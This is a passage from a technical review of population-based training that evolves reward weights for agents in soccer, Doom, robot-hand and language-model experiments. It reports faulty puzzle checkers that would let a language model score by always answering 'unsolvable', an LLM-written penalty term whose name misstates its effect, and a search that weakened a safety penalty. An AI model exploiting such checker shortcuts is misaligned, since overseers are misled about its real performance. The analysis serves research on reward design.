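### What the soccer comparisons leave out

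Liu and colleagues built their method one component at a time and tested each version against three fixed teams. They first added evolution to agents that had no shaping rewards. Play improved quickly once copying began at 2 billion steps, but this gain can't have come from adjusting shaping weights, because the agents had none.

They then added the two speed rewards, which helped players beat a randomly acting opponent much sooner. Every version with these rewards also evolved their weights, so the experiment shows the combined effect of shaping rewards and evolving weights, but not how much worse fixed weights would have been.

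The last addition gave each channel its own discount factor and prediction of future reward. This version reached an average lead of 0.2 goals after 15 billion steps, compared with 35 billion for the version without this addition. It eventually did worse against the three fixed teams but had the highest Elo rating in a tournament between the trained populations. These results can conflict because win rates in this game can be circular. Separate discount factors apparently speed up learning, but the evidence that they produce better players is mixed.

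The most informative run would have held the four reward weights fixed while keeping the population, the copying and the evolving learning rates. Without it, we can't tell whether the trend in the weights improved play or merely didn't harm it.

### Humanoid football and two rewards too many

Two years later, much of the same team tried a harder version of the game. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) replaced the simple bodies with humanoids with 56 controllable joint movements. The players first learned to move by imitating recordings of people, and then practised four drills, such as dribbling and shooting. After the drills, populations of 16 agents played two-against-two football, with an extra training term that kept their behaviour close to what they had practised.

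The reward again had four channels, for scoring, conceding, running to the ball and moving the ball towards the goal. But now only the teammate closest to the ball received the reward for running to it. With this change, the designers removed some of the incentive to crowd around the ball. In the earlier game, selection had to reduce that incentive by lowering a weight.

The team composition also favoured cooperation more strongly than in the 2019 game, where a player's teammate was usually competing with it for survival. Each team consisted of two copies of one agent, so a player that helped its teammate always helped its own policy in the rankings.

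The players again went from chasing the ball to playing as a team. After about five hours of training, the ball's position influenced a player's actions 40 times as much as the teammate's position did. By the end, it had less than 5 times as much influence. When one player was near the ball, its teammate usually stayed away, and about 40% of passes travelled more than 10 metres. The designers' changes probably contributed to this, so it doesn't show on its own that selection improved the reward.

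The comparison runs are more revealing. Liu and colleagues trained three populations under each of four schemes:

| Scheme | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard: drills and four reward channels | Best |
| Drills, with rewards only for scoring and conceding | Very poor; players scored but couldn't get up after falling |
| Four reward channels, no drills | Poor; some players rolled across the pitch instead of running |
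| Standard, plus two rewards for teamwork | Good, but generally worse than standard |

A reward can become less useful as it moves towards the goal. The second scheme had the reward most like the goal but produced some of the worst players. This agrees with the grid-world experiments, in which a reward close to the fitness measure was often hard to learn from.

The fourth scheme is a more direct test of the search. Its two extra rewards were for kicking the ball towards a teammate and for spreading out to control more of the pitch. These players moved the ball towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly on average than players in the standard scheme, even though both rewards sound helpful. Their speed, ball control and ability to get up were about the same.

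With the two extra weights close to zero, the reward would have been almost identical to the standard one. A search that reliably moved rewards towards the goal should have found this solution or a better one, and it did not. Alternatively, the weights may have fallen only after the extra rewards had taught the players lasting habits. Either way, selection did not protect the agents from two plausible but unhelpful rewards.

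Liu and colleagues suspect that a population of 16 was too small for so many weights. Not counting learning rates, the outer loop in the standard scheme tuned 13 settings: four reward weights, four discount factors, four weights for the drills and one for the drills' overall influence. Adding two more rewards, each with its own discount factor, raised this to 17. There were then more settings than agents, and good values in most settings can easily mask a bad value in one.

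The copying rule may have added to the problem, because the agent with the lowest fitness copied a random other agent, not one of the best. Selection therefore removed the worst settings but did not otherwise favour the best over the average. Good tests of the explanation would be a larger population, or a run with 16 agents and a stricter rule for choosing which agent to copy.

### Duels in Doom

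*Sample Factory*, the training system for 3D games, applied evolved rewards to one-on-one matches in the shooter Doom. Agents gained reward for killing or damaging the opponent and for picking up new weapons. They lost reward for dying, losing armour and switching weapons too often. Fitness was 1 if the agent outscored its opponent and 0 otherwise.

Eight agents trained for 2.5 billion frames each. At every round of mutation, each reward weight of an agent in the bottom 70% of the population had a 15% chance of rising or falling by a factor of 1.2. There were 500 rounds, so a weight could change about 75 times. If a weight had no effect on winning, even half that many changes would typically raise or lower it by a factor of about three. There was therefore much more mutation than in soccer, and random drift could be much larger.

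It isn't clear how far selection could counteract this drift, because the paper describes copying in two different ways. In the main text, a weak agent copies both the network and the settings of the best agent. In the appendix, an agent in the worst 30% receives the network of a random agent in the best 30% if their win rates differ by at least 0.35, and the appendix doesn't mention copying settings. If agents copied only networks, a good set of reward weights could last longer, because agents in the top 30% do not mutate, but it could not spread directly.

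Unlike the Capture the Flag agents, the Doom agents did not receive their last reward as an input, because it could reveal hidden information, such as how much damage a shot had done. Evolved weights therefore could not help them by making the reward a more informative input.

The best agent from this population then played 100 matches against the best agent from a population that had trained only against the game's scripted bots. It won 78, lost 3 and drew 19. *Sample Factory* attributes the result to population-based training, but both populations used it and mutated their reward weights. They differed in their opponents and fitness measures. The agents that trained against bots soon won every match, so the researchers selected them by number of kills instead of wins. The result is good evidence for training against other learners, but it doesn't show whether evolving the reward helped.

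### Robot hands

Robot manipulation has a clearer goal than a competitive game, because success doesn't depend on an opponent. In *DexPBT*, Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot arm with a four-fingered hand to pick up an object and then hold it at a target, throw it into a container or turn it to match a target position. They also built versions of the holding and turning tasks in which two arms had to pass the object between them. An episode ended after 50 successes in a row or at the first failure.

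The reward guides the robot through the task in stages:

r = r_reach + r_pick + r_target − r_velocity

- r_reach = α_reach × max(d_closest − d, 0), where d is the hand's distance from the object and d_closest is the smallest distance so far in this attempt.
- r_pick is α_pick times the object's height above the table until it reaches 15 cm, when the robot gets a single bonus, r_picked.
- r_target works like r_reach, but for the object's distance from the target, and only after the robot has lifted the object. Reaching the target earns a large bonus, r_success.
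- r_velocity is a penalty for fast joint movements.

The robot receives the reaching reward only when its hand gets closer to the object than it has been before. If the hand starts 50 cm away and α_reach is 50, the reward can total at most 25, so the robot gains nothing by hovering near the object. The stages also prevent conflicts between rewards. Petrenko and colleagues explain that if the rewards for lifting the object and for approaching the target applied at the same time, the robot might slide the object to the edge of the table nearest the target and then stop trying to lift it.

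The lifting reward has no such limit. If we take the formula literally and measure height in metres, a robot that holds the object just below 15 cm gets almost 20 × 0.15 = 3 at every step with the starting weights. With γ = 0.99, holding it there forever would be worth nearly 300, about as much as the bonus for lifting it fully. A robot that can finish the task does far better by continuing, since success earns 1,000, but one that can't may have little reason to lift the object higher. Selection on completed tasks could remove agents that keep holding the object just below 15 cm.

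### Selecting robots by success

The selection score is separate from the reward. At first, the robot only has to bring the object to within 7.5 cm of the target. Whenever it averages more than three successes, this tolerance falls by 10%, and after 20 such reductions it reaches the final 1 cm. Agents in the same population can be at different tolerances ε, so the number of successes N alone would favour those with easier targets. The score is therefore

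(7.5 − ε) ÷ 6.5 + 0.01 N while ε is above 1 cm, and 1 + N at 1 cm.

An agent with ten successes at 4.25 cm scores 0.6, while one with ten successes at 1 cm scores 11.

The outer loop evolved five reward coefficients: α_reach, α_pick, r_picked, α_target and r_success. It also tuned settings such as the discount factor and the size of network updates. Every 20 million steps, the system ranked the agents. The top 30% continued unchanged, the middle 40% mutated their settings, and the bottom 30% copied a random agent from the top group and then mutated. In a mutation, each setting had a 20% chance of being multiplied or divided by a random number between 1.1 and 1.5. After a change, an agent had 50 million steps to adapt before the next ranking could affect it.

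Petrenko and colleagues compared the best of eight PBT agents with the best of eight independent runs that used the same amount of computing. PBT did better in all five tasks, and in three the independent runs achieved almost nothing. None of the independent runs reached the 1 cm tolerance when turning an object with one arm. With two arms, the best PBT agent reached nearly 40 successes in a row. With one arm, a population of 32 with twice as much training per agent exceeded 42 successes in a row.

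This is a large practical gain, but the independent runs lacked every part of PBT. They could not copy a better network, adjust the size of their updates or change their reward coefficients. In a task where many runs get stuck, copying the few that succeed could explain much of the improvement.

The evolved coefficients don't clearly move towards the goal either. In the one final set that the paper lists, the success bonus was about the same size relative to most of the other coefficients as it was at the start. A shift may have been less necessary than in soccer, because the stages already stop the early rewards once they are no longer needed. The robots also moved too aggressively for real hardware to be safe, and neither the selection score nor the evolved coefficients addressed this.

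### Newer robotics and the effect of copying

*Isaac Lab* (2025), a framework for training robots in simulation, includes a version of DexPBT's method that developers can apply to their own tasks and settings. Its description of the method emphasises that training results vary a lot between runs, especially for robots with many joints and for sparse rewards, and that spreading the best runs through the population makes training more stable.

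In *ADEPT*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) used PBT to tune the learning algorithm for two more advanced arm-and-hand systems, one with the same type of arm and hand as in DexPBT. The robots first learned to move simple objects to target positions. The researchers then gave them new rewards for tasks such as inserting a peg into a hole. With ordinary training, the success rate at moving objects dropped to zero within a few updates. A much lower learning rate prevented this.

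The robots' observations changed along with their rewards, so the new rewards may not have been the main cause. The result still illustrates a risk of changing a trained network's reward. The small mutations and the adaptation period in DexPBT probably reduce this risk but slow the search.

Copying can help even if no settings change. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) studies eight agents that take turns learning, so each gets an eighth of the usual updates. The worst fifth regularly copy from the best fifth, and all settings stay fixed. The final agent is an average of the eight networks. On a simulated running robot, it scored 0.98, where 1 was the best result among the methods compared. A single agent with an eighth of the updates scored 0.77.

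The agents in that experiment learned a series of tasks, and the averaging may have contributed to the result. Even so, the result makes it risky to attribute the whole difference between PBT and independent runs to evolved rewards.

*Reward Training Wheels* (2025) offers a better comparison, though it doesn't use PBT. In it, a second learning agent, the teacher, sets the weights of a robot's auxiliary rewards and learns from how well the robot performs. On driving through confined spaces and over rough ground, the teacher's rewards led to higher success rates in fewer training steps than either fixed weights chosen by experts or weights that changed at random. The comparison with random weights is especially useful because it shows that changing the reward wasn't enough by itself. These results make it more plausible that adjusting weights towards a measure of success can help, but a teacher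 that learns from each adjustment may be considerably better at it than PBT's mutation and copying.

### How far the claim holds

In the soccer experiment, the reward for running to the ball and the longer time horizons on scoring and conceding support the claim that selection moves the internal reward towards the goal. The penalty for conceding is at best a partial success, because it moved away from the goal before it returned. Humanoid football is evidence against the claim holding in general, because selection failed to overcome the harm from two extra rewards.

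The experiments with Doom duels, robot hands and football (two of them) don't settle the question, because none compared evolved weights with fixed ones while keeping the rest of PBT the same. The Capture the Flag experiment came closest, but its fixed reward also covered fewer events than the evolved one.

These results better fit a narrower claim, that selection can reduce a shaping reward once it starts to lower the win rate, if the drop is large enough to affect the rankings and the population is large enough for the number of weights. The experiments don't suggest that selection will keep reducing the reward once the drop is too small to affect the rankings.

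## How selection can favour the wrong reward weights

Selection can spread a reward weight that makes agents worse, which does more harm than leaving an unhelpful reward in place. In the simplest case, the weight belongs to an agent with a good network.

### Shared credit

Suppose agents A and B start with equal ratings and differ in two settings. B has a better learning rate. B also has a reward weight of 2 for some event, while A has a weight of 1, and the larger weight makes an agent learn to play slightly worse. By the next comparison, their ratings have changed as follows:

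| Agent | Gain from learning rate | Loss from reward weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (weight 1) | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B (weight 2) | 120 | 30 | 90 |

B is 70 points ahead, so A copies B's network, learning rate and reward weight. Both agents now have the harmful weight, so selection can no longer favour the smaller one. Mutation could reintroduce a smaller weight, but getting back to about 1 would take three decreases of 20%. Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a gene becomes common because it sits close to a useful one.

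The crossover in the 2019 soccer experiments partly separates the good setting from the bad one. Since A takes each of B's settings only half the time, it ends up with B's network and one of four equally likely combinations:

| Learning rate | Reward weight | Gain by the next comparison |
|---|---|---|
| B's | A's | 120 |
| B's | B's | 90 |
| A's | A's | 20 |
| A's | B's | −10 |

In the first row, the two agents have the same network and learning rate and differ only in the reward weight, so the next comparison is a fair test of that weight. A moves 30 points ahead, more than the 21-point gap at which a soccer agent copies another. B then has a 50% chance of taking A's smaller weight.

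Crossover can also break up settings that work well together. Suppose two soccer players each get a steady reward for running to the ball. One has a weight of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, and the other has a weight of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Both have a discounted return of 10 from this reward. If a copy takes the weight of 1 from one and the discount factor of 0.99 from the other, its discounted return from the reward is 100, and it has a much stronger incentive to chase the ball than either original.

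Runs that copy networks but never change the settings show how much a good network can achieve without better settings. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, trained groups of eight language models to solve logic puzzles. The reward was always 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and PBT tuned settings such as the learning rate. They ran the experiment from a carefully tuned starting point and from a deliberately poor one. The table gives the average percentage of test puzzles solved late in training.

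| Training | Tuned start | Poor start |
|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 75.40 | 40.87 |
| Copying networks only | 77.73 | 70.07 |
| Full PBT | 77.59 | 76.40 |

When training started from tuned settings, copying networks produced the whole gain. Full PBT also changed the settings and spread those changes through the population, but the changes made no noticeable difference to the score. A setting can therefore become common in a successful population without contributing to its success. When training started from poor settings, changing them added about six points, so selection did find better settings when there was a lot to gain from them.

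The search sometimes makes the settings worse. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* includes runs on simulated robots in which agents copied networks but kept standard settings throughout. On two of the robots, these runs beat independent training, but performance dropped when PBT also tuned the learning rate and the entropy cost. The paper attributes the drop to choosing settings for their immediate effect.

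### Short-term gains

PBT compares agents long before training ends, so it favours whatever improves performance early. Jaderberg and colleagues called the method "inherently greedy" when they introduced it in 2017, and the Capture the Flag paper also lists greediness as a limitation. In the 2017 Atari experiments, populations of ten or fewer agents gave less reliable and sometimes poorer results, because a small population can easily get stuck in a local optimum. Populations of 20 to 40 gave consistent gains.

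For example, suppose an agent trained with one reward gains 30 rating points a round for three rounds, then stops improving. An agent trained with another reward gains 20 points a round for ten rounds. After three rounds, the first agent leads by 90 to 60. Under the soccer rule, the second agent can then copy the first and lose its own network. If it had not copied, it would have taken the lead in round five and finished 110 points ahead.

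A stricter copying rule would have saved it. With a threshold of 74 points, which is one reading of the Capture the Flag rule, the 30-point gap would not have triggered a copy. Xu and colleagues use two thresholds for a similar reason. A model moderately far behind the best changes its settings but keeps its network, and only a model further behind copies another.

The best-studied example of greediness is the learning rate. Lowering it usually improves a network's score at once, but a network that keeps a high rate for longer often ends up better. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, found that PBT lowered the rate too early when training networks to classify photographs. Their remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. With two groups, it works like this:

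1. The first group runs ordinary PBT and selects for the current score.
2. The second group can use settings that pay off later, such as a high learning rate.
3. A separate worker, the *evaluator*, copies a network from the second group and trains it with the settings of the best agent in the first.
4. FIRE PBT compares evaluators from the point where they reach similar scores. A network whose evaluator then improves faster gets a higher fitness.
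5. If an evaluator clearly outperforms the best agent in the first group, that agent takes over its network.

A network trained at a high learning rate can therefore survive a low current score if it improves quickly once the rate drops. To test the learning-rate schedules that each search found, Dalibard and Jaderberg used them to train networks from scratch. Networks trained with PBT's schedules reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for FIRE PBT's and 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. On two simulated robots, FIRE PBT also learned faster than PBT and reached higher final scores.

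The method assumes that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* calls this a strong assumption and proposes a more direct approach, in which some agents train for longer before being compared. It divides 32 agents into four groups of eight, which copy and mutate every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps.

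Networks can move between the groups in either direction, but settings move only from a slower group to a faster one. An agent that copies from a slower group takes both the network and the settings, while an agent that copies from a faster group takes only the network and uses the settings of the best agent in its own group. A setting that gave the faster group a quick gain therefore can't spread to the slower group with the network. This reduces both greediness and shared credit.

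The table shows the best agents' scores after a billion steps, averaged over the middle half of seven runs. Random search trains 32 agents with different fixed settings, without copying between agents.

| Simulated robot | Random search | PBT | Multiple-frequency PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
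| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

After 1 billion steps, PBT did worse than random search on four of the five robots. On Walker2D, it led by 3,822 to 3,309 after 50 million steps but gained almost nothing in the remaining 950 million. Multiple-frequency PBT did best on all five robots, both at 50 million steps and at 1 billion.

In this experiment, PBT copied every million steps, or 0.1% of training. In Capture the Flag, an agent had to wait at least 1,000 matches between changes, which is 4.5 million steps, or about 0.2% of its training. That wait gives little protection against short-sighted selection, though the tasks are too different to conclude that the Capture the Flag search was equally short-sighted.

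These two papers tuned settings such as learning rates and entropy costs, and they report no results for either remedy on reward weights. Greedy selection could do similar damage to a weight that only becomes useful later, such as the penalty for conceding a goal in soccer. If every agent's penalty fell to a tenth of its original size, restoring it would take 13 increases of 20%. Selection can reverse such a fall, as it did in soccer, but by then the players may have missed a long period of learning to defend.

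### Win rates that depend on the population

An agent's win rate depends on which opponents it meets. Suppose 30 agents play rock-paper-scissors, and 20 always play scissors, 5 always play rock and 5 always play paper. Counting a draw as half a win, rock scores 76% against the rest of the population, scissors 50% and paper 24%. If rock represented a style of play produced by a large reward for tagging, that reward would spread. As rock became common, paper would win more often, and selection would favour whatever reward produced paper. The reward weights could keep changing without any agent becoming harder to beat overall.

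Liu and colleagues found a cycle like this in soccer. They ran a million matches between ten teams that they had trained in different ways, and three of these teams stood out:

- A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B.
- B won or drew 71.1% of its matches against C.
- C won or drew 65.3% of its matches against A.

These percentages include draws, so they alone don't show that each team beat the next more often than it lost. Liu and colleagues also compared the average goal differences and concluded that the results were circular.

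Elo ratings cannot represent a cycle, because they put all the teams on a single scale. Of the ten teams, B had the highest rating (1084), C had 1069, and A was fifth with 1016. Under the usual formula, B should score about 60% against A (the paper gives 62%), but B won only 40.3% of their matches. An outer loop using these ratings would tend to replace A's reward weights with B's, even though A did well against B.

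*Nash averaging*, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, rates agents without this problem. It is based on a hypothetical game in which two players each choose a team, or a random mixture of teams, and the chosen teams play each other. The method finds a mixture that no team can beat on average, and rates every team by its expected result against that mixture.

The calculation is short for three teams in a cycle. To keep it simple, suppose that none of the matches above were draws. A's margin over B is then 59.7 − 40.3 = 19.4 percentage points, B's margin over C is 42.2, and C's margin over A is 30.6. Each team's share of the mixture is proportional to the margin between the other two:

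A : B : C = 42.2 : 30.6 : 19.4, or about 46%, 33% and 21%.

Against this mixture, A gains 0.33 × 19.4 = 6.4 points from its matches with B and loses 0.21 × 30.6 = 6.4 from its matches with C, so its expected margin is zero, and so are B's and C's. The team that Elo ranked fifth has the largest share of the mixture. The actual shares in the soccer experiment came from goal differences and would not match these figures.

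Adding copies of a team doesn't change the ratings, because the copies split that team's share of the mixture. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the 20 scissors players would together count for one third of the mixture, so their number would no longer make rock look strong.

Liu and colleagues used Nash averaging to choose opponents for evaluating their trained players, but the outer loop still selected by Elo. Using Nash averaging for selection would be harder because a population of 32 has 496 possible pairs, and all of their results change as the agents learn. All teams in the Nash equilibrium mixture also get the same rating, so there would be no reason to copy one over another. That would help preserve different styles of play but would not identify the best reward.

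A simpler precaution is to include some fixed opponents from outside the population. In soccer, matches against the three fixed teams revealed a weakness in the players with separate discount factors that did not show in their Elo ratings. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the training population lacked variety. But agents may eventually learn to beat those particular opponents too.

### What the fitness measure leaves out

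Selection does not directly protect anything the fitness measure omits. For example, Petrenko and colleagues trained robot hands using a fitness measure that included only precision and successes, and the robots learned to move aggressively enough to risk damaging real equipment.

The outer loop did not tune the penalty for fast joint movements, but the five coefficients it did tune had all grown by about 10% to 50% in the final set the paper lists. The penalty therefore shrank by about a quarter relative to the bonus for success. This may have been chance, since the result comes from a single agent, but it shows that a search can weaken a safety penalty without changing it, by raising the other rewards.

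Letting the search tune the penalty too would probably not have helped, because selection would have reduced it further if faster robots succeeded more often. The designers could instead include speed in the fitness measure, but they would have to decide how much it matters. At the final precision, a rough robot with 40 successes scores 41 and a gentle one with 35 scores 36. Selection would favour the gentle robot only if the rough one lost more than five points for its movements.

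Petrenko and colleagues suggest building conservative movement into the robot's control system instead. This restriction applies however the reward weights evolve. It is probably the better way to prevent damage that nobody would accept in exchange for more successes, provided engineers can describe the dangerous movements in advance.

A fitness measure can also contain mistakes. Xu and colleagues found many faults in the logic puzzles they used for language models. About half of the sliding-tile puzzles in one set had no solution, so a model could get about half the marks by always answering that the puzzle was unsolvable. One checker accepted arithmetic operations that the rules did not allow. The same checkers supplied the training reward and the selection score, so training and selection would both have favoured these shortcuts. Xu and colleagues corrected the faults for their experiments.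 Where nobody can inspect every task, a separate checker for selection would be a useful safeguard, since it may reject shortcuts that the training checker accepts.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

An evolved reward may also work well only for the kind of agent used to test it during the search. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using a version of Singh and colleagues' grid world with food and water. The goal was to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. They tested 5,196 rewards, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. For each reward they trained ten agents by Q-learning, first with one set of learning settings and then with others.

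One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. Over 1,000 further runs, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger during training. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same reward led to only about 13,000 such steps.

Booth and colleagues then ranked all the rewards under each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, so a reward that beat another under the first setting had only about a 54% chance of beating it under the second, ignoring ties. Changing the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 gave a similar tau of 0.11.

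Booth and colleagues also compared 107 rewards across four learning algorithms. The best reward differed in five of the six pairs of algorithms. In the sixth pair, both algorithms did best when the reward was the goal itself, with 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. One shaped reward scored about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another. When they repeated that comparison with 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large but had shrunk, as one would expect when researchers pick the most extreme of many results. PBT has the same problem whenever it copies an agent whose high score was partly luck.

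In a second experiment, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. Almost all added shaping rewards, although the available algorithms could learn from the goal alone. The researchers counted a person as having overfitted if one of their earlier rewards did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. By this measure, 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts had overfitted. The measure is rather broad, since the final choice could still have been the best for the algorithm that the person used.

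More than half of the 30 participants also submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in some layouts. Most participants judged how good each state was in isolation and overlooked how rewards add up over time. One reward, for instance, made it best to stay by the water when the food was far away.

Automated search should reduce this second kind of mistake. It scores agents by what they achieve, so a reward that keeps them at the water will do badly, as long as the tests include layouts where this happens. Overfitting to the learner could get worse, because a search can try far more rewards than a person can and keep the one that best suits a particular network and its settings. This is an advantage if people only want the agent that the search produced, but a problem if they want to reuse the reward for a different agent.

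Booth and colleagues note that automated methods often choose a reward first and keep it fixed while tuning everything else. Their results suggest that tuning the reward and the other settings together would work better. PBT already does this, but its reward weights may then depend on the learning rate, the discount factor and the stage of training at which they evolved.

In the 2026 language-model experiments, Xu and colleagues partly tested whether the evolved settings could be reused. They combined the final settings of eight models into one fixed set, using the median for most numerical settings, and trained eight new models with it from the beginning. The new models did better than models with the original settings but worse than the PBT population, so some of the benefit carried over to new runs. The test did not include a different kind of model or a different reward.

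The most direct remedy is to score each reward on several kinds of learner and keep one that works reasonably well for all of them. With three algorithms, this would take about three times as much computing per reward. Crossover takes less computing and gives some of the same protection. It keeps pairing each reward weight with new learning rates and discount factors, so a weight that helps only in one combination is less likely to spread. The protection is weaker because every agent in the population usually has the same type of network and learning algorithm.

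## How much of an evolved reward people still choose

Selection can spread reward weights by luck, or weights that suit only one kind of learner, so it matters whether anyone agreed to them. In Capture the Flag, it seems that nobody did. This leads to a simple argument:

1. The reward weights are part of the objective on which an agent trains.
2. A program set their values.
3. No person approved those values.
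4. The agents therefore trained on an objective that nobody chose.

### What people decided in Capture the Flag

The first premise is mostly true, as the flag loop illustrates.

A program set the final reward weights, but only within limits that people had chosen. Jaderberg and colleagues listed the thirteen events, gave each a fixed sign, and picked the starting range, the size of the mutations and the fitness measure. Fixing the signs left only one of the 2¹³ = 8,192 possible combinations of bonuses and penalties. The list of events ruled out many more possibilities, such as a reward for staying close to a teammate.

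Within these limits, the researchers did not set the agent's priorities. If the system drew the starting weights separately, the ratio between any two could be anywhere from 1:100 to 100:1. These ratios matter when an agent has to choose between events. Suppose an agent is three seconds away from both the enemy flag and an opponent who is carrying off its own team's flag. If we ignore everything that happens afterwards, training favours the event with the larger weight. Under Quake points, the agent should tag the carrier, because that is worth 2 points and picking up the flag is worth 1. With evolved weights, the better choice depends on the weights for those two events, which no person set.

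It also appears that nobody approved the values. When a weaker agent copied a stronger one, the system altered the weights and training continued. Jaderberg and colleagues don't describe anyone checking the new weights, and they present the method as "removing the need for manual reward shaping". They studied the trained agents closely, but someone can approve of how an agent plays without approving of the weights behind it.

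The argument is therefore slightly overstated. Although nobody chose the trade-offs, people chose which events could be traded off and how to judge the result.

### Tuning the weights by hand

Engineers usually tune the weights themselves instead, which may involve less choice than it seems to. An engineer might raise the penalty for opponents' captures by 20%, retrain the agents and keep the change if they win more often. Repeating this process carries out the outer loop by hand. The win rate determines the penalty in both cases, and the engineer doesn't need an opinion about how large it should be.

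But the engineer has to look at each number to type it, and can reject it. They might turn down a huge bonus for tagging even if it raised the win rate, perhaps because they don't want aggressive agents or suspect that the bonus would backfire against new opponents. Adding a similar check to the Capture the Flag run would have been impractical. Thirty agents with up to 450 alterations each could produce 13,500 in total, and about half of these would change at least one reward weight. At a minute each, a person would need about 110 hours to check those.

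An engineer can also train two agents from the same starting point with only one weight changed, which avoids the problem of shared credit.

Even so, people who choose weights by hand often don't know whether the weights are good. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% reported designing rewards by trial and error and 89% considered their own rewards suboptimal. Many participants in the experiment by Booth and colleagues also chose their own numbers, and presumably did not intend the failures that resulted.

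The Quake points are an odd example of a reward set by hand. The game's designers presumably chose the values, such as making a capture worth six pick-ups, to score human players rather than to train an agent.

### Evolving a network that computes the reward

A table of weights can reward only the events that someone has listed in it. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) replaced the table with a small neural network and evolved the network's parameters.

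The experiments used two games in which five agents collect apples worth 1 each, and each agent has an incentive to do what is bad for the group. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clean a polluted aquifer, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and not at all once an area is bare.

Agent i trained on the apples it collected plus an extra reward:

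u_i = v₁ max(0, w₁·f_i + b₁) + v₂ max(0, w₂·f_i + b₂)

- f_i is a list of five numbers, one for each player, with agent i's own number first. In the more successful version, each number is a running total of that player's recent rewards. It shrinks by 2.5% per step, so an apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps.
- w₁ and w₂ each contain five weights, one for each player.
- b₁, b₂, v₁ and v₂ are single numbers.

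The network has 14 parameters in total, only one more than the number of reward weights in Capture the Flag. However, it can represent rules that a table of event weights can't. Suppose F is the sum of all five running totals and the search arrives at

u = max(0, F) − 2 max(0, F − 10).

The extra reward rises until F reaches 10, then falls, and becomes a penalty when F exceeds 20. An agent with this reward would benefit from the group collecting apples, but only up to a certain pace. No person would have picked the limit of 10, or even decided that there should be a limit.

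Unlike the weights in Capture the Flag, these parameters could also change sign, because mutations added or subtracted 0.1. An agent that gained reward when others collected apples could therefore have descendants that lost reward when others did.

Wang and colleagues tried giving each agent its own reward network, which evolved according to that agent's return. They also tried evolving reward networks in a separate population, with all five players in an episode sharing one network whose fitness was the group's total return.

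| Reward network | Choice of players | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Total reward of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| One per agent | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent | Similarly cooperative agents together | Very good in both games |
| One shared by all five players | Random | About equally good |

The two versions with random players show how much influence people can have through the fitness measure. Both used the same games and form of reward, but one search produced mostly selfish rewards and the other produced rewards that led agents to cooperate. The researchers chose both the fitness measure and how the network was shared, and they changed both between versions, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. They also specified that the reward should serve the group, though they didn't have to specify how much an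 agent should value another agent's apples.

The final parameters could be only partly interpreted. In Cleanup, one of the two v values was close to zero, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a simple rule that rewards agents when others receive rewards. In Harvest, both were large and had opposite signs, perhaps to discourage over-harvesting. The weights inside the network were positive but otherwise arbitrary, so a reader would have to calculate what one player's apple is worth to another in each situation.

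### Reward code from a language model

A language model can write the reward as ordinary program code, which gives the search much more freedom. *Eureka* established the basic procedure:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A separate policy trains on each reward that runs without errors.
3. A fitness function from the people who built the benchmark scores each policy, for example by whether the robot completed the task.
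4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function and a summary of how its components changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran a five-round search five times, sampling 400 reward functions in total. The resulting rewards matched or beat those written by experts on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks. The average improvement was 52%.

GPT-4 had much more freedom than the search in Capture the Flag because it could rewrite a formula or add a new term as well as change a weight. In a few cases, its rewards were negatively correlated with the experts' rewards but produced much better policies. A reviewer who rejected every reward that looked wrong might therefore have rejected some of the best ones.

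Reward code is easier to read than a neural network, but its labels can mislead. One example in the paper is a reward for turning an object, which includes a term called "angular velocity penalty". The term is zero up to a speed of 0.5 and then equals

exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)).

The reward subtracts 0.2 times this amount. The penalty is almost 0.2 just above the threshold but only 0.016 at a speed of 1, so it shrinks as the object spins faster. The name suggests the opposite, so anyone who approved this reward based on its variable names would have misunderstood what it does.

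Ma and colleagues also started some searches from an expert's reward. The resulting reward beat both the expert's and that of an ordinary *Eureka* search on every task where they tried this, even when the expert's reward was poor. They suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. This would be a good reason to have people name the events and a search set the weights, as in Capture the Flag.

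### Newer systems that write reward code

Later systems changed how the search chooses what to try next. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) maintains several populations of reward functions and combines the best parts of different ones. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the candidates as a tree and searches its branches. *EvoNav* (2026), a robot navigation system, saves computing power by discarding poor candidates with low-compute tests before it trains full policies.

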